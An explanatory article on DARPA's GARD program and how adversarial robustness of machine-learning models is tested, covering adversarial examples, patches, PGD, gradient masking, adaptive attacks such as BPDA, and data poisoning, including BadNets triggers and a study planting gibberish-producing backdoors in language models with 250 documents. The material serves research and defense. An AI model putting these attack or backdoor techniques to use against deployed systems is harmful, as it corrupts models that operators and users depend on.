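# DARPA's GARD program and how adversarial robustness is tested

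## What is an adversarial attack, and why is robustness hard to test?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model give wrong answers by tampering with its inputs or the data it learns from. A model is robust to the extent that it still answers correctly under attack. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program to develop defenses against such attacks.

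"Deception" in the program's name means fooling a model by manipulating its inputs or training data, not AI systems deceiving people. In DARPA's 2019 announcement of the program, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, the machine-learning system is always the target of the deception.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known kind, the change is too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then fooled GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the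 time, with little computation by shifting each pixel value by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, and a photograph can have hundreds of thousands of values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. Theorists are still working on the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*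 (2026) starts from the same observation, that two pictures can look identical to a person and get different labels.

An evasion attack alters the input to a model that has already been trained, for example with invisible pixel changes or stickers. DARPA's announcement mentions, as a commonly cited example, a self-driving car whose software mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit. In the experiment that fits this description, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph they took from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. The car was not self-driving, and the researchers had built the classifier themselves. They filmed with a smartphone mounted on the car,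 which went at most 20 mph, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it. With a partly random crop, the stickers produced the intended wrong label about 70% of the time. The attack worked on a physical object, but the experiment is weak evidence of what a self-driving vehicle would have done.

An adversarial patch is a printed or rendered pattern that an attacker places in a scene, and it makes no attempt at subtlety. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, which a standard classifier labeled "banana" with 97% confidence. They laid a small, garish sticker beside it and the label became "toaster", with 99% confidence. They had optimized the sticker over many pictures at once, at random positions, sizes and angles, so whoever uses it needs to know nothing about the scene. (Pasting in a picture of an actual toaster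 worked much less well.)

A poisoning attack happens earlier, by corrupting the data a model learns from. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger dropped by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the classifier on ordinary pictures would have found nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the whole training process, which is a strong assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker controlled only some of the documents used to train a language model. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers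 inside a network) produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

These attacks count against a defense only if its builders claimed it would withstand them. A threat model defines that claim by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace the stop sign with a speed-limit sign.

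The attacker may want any wrong answer at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted one, like "Speed Limit 45"). Most research on images has limited the attacker with a simple rule that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed budget $\epsilon$, for instance 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The rule is appealing because it is exact. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, and the toaster sticker falls outside it entirely. They argue for keeping it because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

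An attacker's knowledge of a system can range from white-box to black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's design, its weights and how any defense works. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. White-box tests are harsher, and Carlini and colleagues recommend them based on an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack under the same limits, but the reverse is not true.

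A model's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on whether the attacker has its weights. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one of their own models twice with the same method. The model got 50.0% of the altered pictures right when they computed them on the model itself, and 64.2% when they computed them on a separately trained copy, as an attacker without the weights might.

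### An attack is a search

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker can turn this around by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the picture to raise the loss. For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, a model with weights $\theta$ and a set $S$ of allowed changes $\delta$, the attacker wants

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

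Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of useful size, so attackers climb. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name goes uphill on the loss when attackers use it:

1. Start from a random picture within the allowed distance of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel value, its sign tells whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it.
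3. Move every value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left its allowed range back to the edge of that range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then look at the model's answer.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

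If a pixel has a value of 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, PGD can move the value anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet, is a simpler predecessor of PGD that takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$.

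Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For every batch of training pictures, the developer first runs the attack against the network as it currently stands, then updates the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

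How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained against their one-step attack and cut a network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured that with the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later found that when the budget is large, networks trained on one-step examples show no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD did help, but it took more computation and lowered benign accuracy, the share of inputs a model gets right when nobody attacks.

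### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right under the worst change the threat model allows. Measuring it directly would require checking every allowed change to every picture. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images, consists of 3,072 numbers. With a budget of 8, each number can take up to 17 values, so a single picture has up to $17^{3072}$ allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

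Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker searches for such failures deliberately, so the tester has to do the same by running attacks.

But an attack can only show that a model is not robust on a picture, by finding an allowed change that fools it. If the attack finds none, there may be no such change, or the search may have been poor. Accuracy under any one attack therefore counts every picture on which the model is truly robust, plus those on which the attack missed a change that would have fooled it. This makes it an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

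Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model, trained against PGD, with increasingly strong attacks, and each lowered the bound on its robustness. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. For a handful of pictures, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is evidence about the attacks people know how to run, and they did not claim to have ruled out rare points with much higher loss that the search had missed.

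When testers run several attacks, the way they count the results can make a defense look stronger than it is. In an invented example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right when nobody attacks. Attack A fools it on 300 of those 900 images and attack B on 500, with 250 images common to both.

| Attack (invented example) | Images fooled | Still right | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 90% |
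| A | 300 | 600 | 60% |
| B | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| A or B, whichever works on the image | 550 | 350 | 35% |

If a report lists the results for each attack separately, the model's lowest accuracy is 40%. But a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image. Together, A and B fool the model on 300 + 500 − 250 = 550 images, which leaves 350 classified correctly, or 35%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. The 35% is still an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, because a third attack could lower it.

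### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A defense can also make the search fail without making the model any safer. For example, it might round pixel values coarsely before the classifier sees them. A tiny change to a pixel then usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The model is still easy to fool, but weak attacks no longer find the images that fool it. This is called gradient masking, and it can be unintentional. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists symptoms of it. If a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, or a black-box attack more often than a white-box one, something is wrong with the attack that should be stronger. Something is also wrong if an attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time, since an unlimited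 attacker can always win.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs to defeat a particular defense using knowledge of how it works. Against the rounding defense, the tester can send the picture through the rounding step as usual but compute the gradient as if that step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but often accurate enough for the attack to work. Researchers had already broken a series of published defenses with adaptive attacks before GARD began. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded that nobody can automate this work, because each attack must be tuned to the defense. Measured robustness therefore depends partly on the tester's effort and skill. Athalye and colleagues also note that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

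### Measured claims and certified claims

The other kind of claim is a certified one, which comes with a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer. The proof is short for a linear model that decides between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. If an attacker can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$, the score can shift by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. When the score is further from zero than that, no allowed change can flip the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

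The proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. If someone could certify correct answers for 200 of the 1,000 images in the invented example, the model's robust accuracy would be between 20% and 35%.

For deep networks, proofs are much harder to get. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, exact verification was often infeasible even for networks of modest size, and most practical methods needed a network designed for the proof. The best uncertified defenses appeared to withstand far larger changes than anyone could certify, but the evidence for this was that attacks had failed. A certificate also covers only the inputs somebody has checked and the changes the threat model allows. For example, a proof that changing pixels by up to 8 cannot alter the label of one photograph of a stop sign does not cover other photographs or the effect of a sticker.

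## How were robustness claims tested before GARD began?

Before GARD, researchers learned to test defenses mostly by breaking each other's published ones. Three re-evaluations, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, covered 32 published defenses and detectors, and only two kept their claimed robustness. These failures led to testing rules that GARD could draw on.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, many attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so some researchers turned to the more modest goal of detecting them. They built detectors that flag suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers.

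The tests varied how much the attacker knew about the detector. An attacker with "zero knowledge" is unaware of the detector and only tries to fool the classifier. An attacker with "perfect knowledge" has the detector and its parameters. An attacker with "limited knowledge" knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has to train a substitute detector on other data and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original.

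Any useful detector should stop an attacker who is unaware of it, but six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse at this than their developers believed. The developers had often tested against weak attacks. For example, Metzen and colleagues attached a detector to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against a stronger iterative attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered images.

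With perfect knowledge, they evaded all ten. Their usual method was to treat the detector's alarm as one more label. Suppose a classifier gives label $j$ the score $Z_j(x)$, and a detector gives the score $D(x)$, which is positive when it flags the picture. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single classifier with an extra label, "adversarial", whose score is

$$(D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_j(x).$$

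If the highest ordinary score is 10 and $D(x)$ is 0.5, the extra label scores 15 and ranks first. If $D(x)$ is −0.5, it scores 5 and ranks below the top ordinary label. An attacker who gets "dog" to the top of this combined list has both fooled the classifier and avoided the alarm, and an ordinary attack can do this. Such an attack succeeded every time against a detector by Gong and colleagues, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

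A detector by Feinman and colleagues was harder to beat. It runs each picture through the network many times, with a different random selection of units switched off, and flags the picture as adversarial if the answers vary too much. The combined-label attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss function, which varied too widely in size for gradient descent to work well. They then searched for changes that fooled many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than before but were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

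One detection method appeared to work because of a quirk in the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial pictures in MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. MNIST digits sit in the middle of an almost entirely black frame, and attacks leave faint marks on that frame. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such frame. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised researchers not to test on MNIST alone. They also asked researchers to report a detector's false alarm rate, because a detector can catch nearly every attack by flagging nearly every picture.

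### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues then tested all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Because they tested all nine, they could not have picked only easy targets. Seven of the defenses relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

The table lists four of the masked defenses and the accuracy their developers had reported under attack. The datasets and limits on the attacker differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

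| Defense | Accuracy reported by its developers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Image transformations (Guo and colleagues) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" pictures with a second network | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

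Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, which gave about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The developers' own results also contained a warning sign of gradient masking. Their white-box attack reduced the model's accuracy to 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different model reduced it to 67%.

Random resizing posed a different problem for the attacker because a gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next. Xie and colleagues had considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled some of the random choices at each step and averaged the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only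 if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

The partly broken defense, Defense-GAN, uses a second network to replace each picture with a similar one that the network can generate. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The two defenses that were as robust as claimed both used adversarial training. One of them, the PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues, still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

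### Attacking through image compression

One of Guo and colleagues' transformations saved each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. JPEG compression represents each small block of the picture as a set of numbers and rounds them, which masks the gradient as any coarse rounding does.

Call the compression $g$ and the classifier's loss $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(g(x))$ is the gradient of $f$ at the compressed picture, multiplied by the derivative of $g$. Because of the rounding, the derivative of $g$ is zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole product. But a compressed photograph looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the derivative of a function that returns its input unchanged is 1. Athalye and colleagues put this 1 in place of the useless zero:

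$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

They called the technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. Compress the current picture exactly as the defense would. This is part of the forward pass, which computes the model's answer.
2. Run the classifier on the compressed picture and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the compressed picture. This is the backward pass.
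4. Use that gradient to change the uncompressed picture, as if the compression step had not been there.
5. Pull any value that is outside the budget back to the edge, then repeat.

As a simplified example, suppose the compressor rounds to the nearest ten and the current value is 103, which becomes 100. Raising the value to 104 doesn't change the output, so the true gradient is zero and PGD stops. With BPDA, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at 100 instead. If that gradient is positive, the attacker keeps raising the value, and once it passes 105 the compressor's output jumps to 110.

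Athalye and colleagues used this form of BPDA against JPEG compression and combined it with EOT for the transformations that were also random. The 0% in the table is for the strongest of Guo and colleagues' transformations, at the smallest budget they considered, so it is not a separate result for JPEG.

The substitute can be a function other than the identity. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt step from zero to one with a ramp. They used the ramp only on the backward pass, because using the substitute in both directions was much less effective or failed altogether. Tramèr and colleagues later warned that BPDA works only when the blocked step is already almost differentiable.

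### The 2019 guidelines

In February 2019, the same year DARPA announced GARD, Carlini and colleagues drew on this experience in their guide to testing defenses. The group came from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and included people who had built defenses and people who had broken them. Each of the guide's main rules is meant to prevent a mistake that researchers had already made.

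An attack must also stay within the defense's stated threat model to count as breaking it. If a defense claims to withstand changes up to a certain total size, an attack that uses larger changes may reveal something useful, but it does not break the defense. The guide also lets a defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every picture meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

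Adaptive attacks are needed because ready-made attacks can make a defense look more robust than it is. Researchers had tuned existing attacks to existing defenses, so an attack with its default settings may fail against a new defense for reasons unrelated to robustness. Carlini and colleagues particularly caution against relying on the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had devised to illustrate a theory, not as a serious test. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in adversarial training, since the model may have learned to resist only that attack. They reject artificial limits on computation because hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

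Sanity checks catch broken attacks. Some are the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed. Others are just as simple:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not finished.
- Raise the budget gradually and plot the accuracy. It should never go up.
- Try large numbers of random changes. If they find adversarial examples that the main attack missed, the main attack needs work.
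- Run any newly invented attack on a model that is known to be weak. If it fails there too, its failure against the defense means nothing.

Some reported results are clearly impossible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same solid gray. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so a higher score shows that the attack is faulty.

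Releasing the code and the trained model lets other people find remaining mistakes. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors from 2017 because the code was still not public after they contacted the developers. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as evaluating their security. The guide recommends releasing the exact model behind the published numbers and, ideally, a one-line command that runs the whole defense on an input.

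Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to treat their checklist as a test that a defense can pass. A useless defense could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defenses of the time, including that of Mądry and colleagues, didn't satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one paper set out to re-test earlier defenses.

### Shared libraries and public contests

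By then, testers no longer had to write every attack themselves. CleverHans, a library first described in 2016 by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, and Foolbox, released in 2017 by Jonas Rauber and colleagues, provided ready-made code for standard attacks. Papernot and Rauber later helped write the 2019 guide. IBM had also started its own library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The website RobustML tracked published defenses and later attacks on them, so that researchers would not compare their work with claims that had already been disproved.

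A case from 2019 shows why common code was useful. Hu and colleagues tested a detector with their own version of PGD. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another, although the two usually give similar results. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code skipped the step of taking the gradient's sign. Without this step, the size of each move depends on the size of the gradient, which can be tiny when a classifier is confident. Hu and colleagues replied that they had left the step out on purpose, but readers could not have known this because their paper didn't define its version of PGD.

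Public contests also tested robustness claims. At the 2017 NeurIPS conference, Google Brain researchers ran one in which some teams submitted attacks, others submitted defenses, and the organizers scored the entries by running them against each other. This tested defenses against attacks that the defenses' developers had not chosen. But the attackers did not have access to the defenses they would face, so the competition could not replace a white-box test.

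Mądry's group instead issued public challenges for two of its adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Anyone could submit attacks that stayed within a fixed limit on how much they changed the images, and a leaderboard listed the network's accuracy under each attack. The group at first withheld the weights and later released them, which allowed white-box attacks. Outsiders could study a fixed target for as long as they liked, so the challenges came closer to testing adaptive attacks than a tournament does. However, each challenge covered only one network and one kind of change.

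### Thirteen defenses that had passed better tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses that developers had tested against an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in the 2017 re-evaluation to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. All the developers whose work the team examined shared their code, publicly or on request.

In a paper that first appeared in February 2020, they chose thirteen defenses from the main machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and got past all of them. They had picked the defenses for variety, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. But they reported every one they had selected, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results. (The others did not reply.)

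At least four of the thirteen defenses had not faced adaptive attacks, according to Tramèr and colleagues' own case descriptions, so their summary that nearly all had is generous. They point out that one of the four, a defense based on error-correcting codes, came with a claim of nearly 40% accuracy against changes of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which are large enough to turn any image solid gray.

The table gives six of the thirteen, all tested on CIFAR-10.

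| Defense | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy after re-testing | What went wrong in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | No attack that worked from the model's outputs alone, although the design deliberately spoils gradients |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Rounding errors in the computation spoiled the gradients |
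| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | The attacks stopped too early |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged several failed attempts instead of averaging gradients at each step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over the defense's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The attack pursued the wrong objective |

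The ensemble diversity defense combines several networks trained to disagree in their less likely answers. Its measured robustness depended heavily on the tester's persistence. Its developers tested it with many attacks, but several were nearly identical, and they ran them for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they ran the attack three times on each picture. They then switched to a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture that the model already gets wrong and moves back toward the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the remaining pictures lowered it to 0%. Most of the fall came from changing settings on an attack that the developers had already used.

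Asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class, was a more careful piece of work. Its developers had designed an attack specifically for it, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to be robust. But the attack was flawed. It tried to maximize the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes, and it could do that by raising all the detectors' scores equally, without changing the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, pushing its score above all the others, and kept the best result.

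Of the thirteen defenses, the last three in the table kept some accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the defenses' ideas may still help. But ME-Net was less accurate than adversarial training alone, which gave over 40% with the same kind of network, probably because ME-Net's developers had trained the model against an attack that was too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks; the hard part was choosing among public tools and adapting them to each defense. They add that someone can build a defense that stops any given attack but is still easy to fool with others, so no fixed set of attacks can prove that a defense is robust. AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks published the same year, only partly broke two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

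### Who paid for the work

The US military was already funding some of this research. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge funding from the US Air Force's research office, Intel, Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation. Athalye and colleagues list the National Science Foundation (NSF), Qualcomm and Hewlett. The 2019 guide lists no grants, though four of its nine authors worked at Google Brain.

The 2020 paper's funders include the Swiss and US science foundations, the German research ministry, Google, the Open Philanthropy Project and IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The acknowledgments in the October 2020 version also list a DARPA contract (HR001120C0015) right after the grants that supported Aleksander Mądry. They don't name the DARPA program behind it, so the contract alone does not show that GARD funded any of this work.

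## What did DARPA ask for, and how did it plan to score defenses?

DARPA issued *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a call for research proposals numbered HR001119S0026, on February 12, 2019. DARPA wanted defenses that would work against whole classes of attack, tested by someone other than their developers. It also defined two scores and set targets for each phase of the program. Some of the final targets were so high that a defense could reach them only where the existing defense used for comparison barely worked.

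### What DARPA thought was wrong with the field

DARPA described research on adversarial attacks as an arms race in which attackers were ahead. Whenever someone published a defense, someone else found a way around it, and researchers were growing pessimistic about whether good defenses were possible. DARPA had already made this diagnosis in the January 24, 2019 notice that first announced the program, as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It agrees with the re-evaluations of 2017 and 2018, in which academic researchers got past most of the defenses they tested.

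DARPA called adversarial training a promising defense, and a powerful one because it is designed to work against any attack that stays within a chosen limit. But it was slow, and it protected a model only against the kinds of changes the developer had chosen in advance. For example, training a network to withstand small changes to every pixel does not protect it against a large, bright sticker. Other defenses were even narrower and worked only against particular attacks. DARPA blamed this on the lack of a general theory of what makes a learning system vulnerable.

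DARPA also criticized how researchers tested defenses. In its view, they relied on simplistic measures that had little to do with security. They mostly attacked digital still images, often from datasets too simple to be informative, and seldom studied changes to physical objects, although a physical attack gets around any defense that protects only the digital file.

DARPA also objected that researchers often gave attackers unlimited computing power, which it called unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues took nearly the opposite position in their testing guide, published the same month, which advised against artificial limits on an attacker's computation. The two positions suit different purposes. Someone testing whether a defense can fail should not stop the search early, but someone choosing a defense for a car needs to know whether it can run in real time and what resources an attack on it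 would require. DARPA was also interested in these practical questions, and required teams to measure the time and resources their algorithms needed.

### Three objectives in three phases

GARD had three objectives: a theory of what makes a learning system defensible, defense algorithms general enough to stop broad categories of attack, and a way to test defenses in realistic scenarios. The testing was meant to help users tell which defense works best in a given situation with the resources they have. DARPA would not fund research that aimed only at stopping specific attacks.

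The theory teams could look for new measures of robustness, study the causes of vulnerability, work out in which situations a defender can hope to succeed, or calculate what a defender must give up for protection. DARPA expected them to publish their findings and to make measurable progress on at least one of these topics in every phase.

DARPA called the work on defenses the heart of the program. Every defense team had to protect systems that process still images, as well as systems that process audio, video or both. The image datasets had to be about as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 that results on small pictures of handwritten digits can be misleading.

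The program was to last 48 months, with harder tests in each phase:

| Phase | Length | What the defenses had to protect | What DARPA planned to add to the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Systems with one sensor: still images, a single audio source or a single camera | Evasion and poisoning attacks (each team chose which to defend against) |
| 2 | 18 months | Systems with several sensors of the same type, such as multiple cameras | Black-box attacks, combinations of attacks, hidden triggers planted through poisoned data |
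| 3 | 18 months | Systems that combine different types of sensor, such as audio and video | White-box attacks and still more resources |

In Phase 3, DARPA also wanted defenses that could adapt to an attack or collect more data when needed. For instance, a robot that has low confidence in what it has detected might look again from another angle.

The plan put white-box attacks last, although academic testers recommended them. If the evaluators followed the phases literally, a defense could have gone through the first 30 months without facing an attacker who knew how it worked. The evaluators may have been less strict, because elsewhere in the solicitation DARPA promised scenarios with a range of attacker knowledge and did not tie each level to a phase.

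DARPA also listed a "blind" attacker, who knows little about the system and cannot query it. This attacker must work with a substitute model, so a defense that relies on keeping the real model secret gives no protection.

DARPA planned to run all these tests as scenarios. Each scenario would specify a task, a threat model, and limits on both the attacker and the defender. It could also weight kinds of failure differently, for example by penalizing slow defenses or false alarms. DARPA planned at least one test with physical objects in every phase and expected to run the others on digital data or in simulation. In Phase 1, the audio tests were to include telling apart 20 speakers who shared a language and an accent.

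Researchers already knew that a claim of robustness needs a threat model. GARD's plan added that many teams would have to defend against the same threat models, across several types of data, and that someone other than those teams would run the tests.

### Keeping builders and testers apart

Most developers of the defenses described so far had tested their own work. If an attack failed, they had little incentive to look for a better one, and some stopped looking too early, as happened with the ensemble diversity defense.

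DARPA divided this work among three groups:

- The defense teams developed defenses and had to say which scenarios they could handle and where they would break.
- A separate team built the testbed, the software for running the tests. It also had to supply working versions of the attacks and of the baseline defenses, the known defenses that served as a yardstick.
- A government evaluator designed the scenarios and ran the official evaluations on the testbed.

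An organization could submit separate proposals for defense work and for the testbed, but if DARPA selected it for theory or defenses, it could not receive any part of the testbed work. DARPA said this rule was meant to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the test results objective. DARPA did not open the evaluator's job to bids.

This arrangement removed an obvious source of bias, because developers could no longer choose the dataset, attack, number of steps and metric behind the results they reported. It also meant that different defenses would be tested under the same conditions, which had rarely happened outside contests such as the one at NeurIPS in 2017.

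Independent testers still need skill and time to adapt their attacks to each defense. A developer who knows a defense's weak points and attacks them seriously can test it better than an outsider who runs a standard set of attacks. DARPA also limited GARD to published attacks, though the testbed team could adapt them to a scenario.

The separation was also incomplete. DARPA promised the defense teams ample notice of the scenarios and invited them to join discussions about the scenarios. Some notice is reasonable, since nobody can defend against an unspecified threat, but a team that knows the exact data and attacks in advance can tune its defense to them.

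DARPA also wanted the testbed to outlast the program. It asked for a version that other organizations could use, along with a maintained library of attacks from the literature and defenses from GARD. All teams had to deliver their source code. Missing code had slowed earlier re-evaluations, so this requirement would make results easier to check if the code became public.

### What DARPA left out

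GARD was a basic research program. DARPA expected to place no restrictions on publication, so outsiders would be able to read and repeat much of the work. It excluded attacks on military systems and work on military datasets, and it said the scenarios would not imitate any particular Defense Department system. A good score would therefore not show that a defense protects a military sensor.

Under the terms of the solicitation, GARD's teams were not supposed to test on military data. This is easy to miss in later descriptions of the program. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, described a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. His example explains why the military cares about such attacks, not what GARD's teams were supposed to test on.

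DARPA also excluded privacy attacks, such as stealing training data or reconstructing it from a finished model. These attacks can do damage, but they do not make the model give wrong answers. DARPA left out ordinary computer security too, because a hacker who breaks into a server and replaces a model's output has not exploited a weakness in the model itself.

DARPA also excluded robustness to random noise. An engineer may be able to ignore a pattern of pixel changes that random noise is very unlikely to produce, but an attacker can produce that pattern every time.

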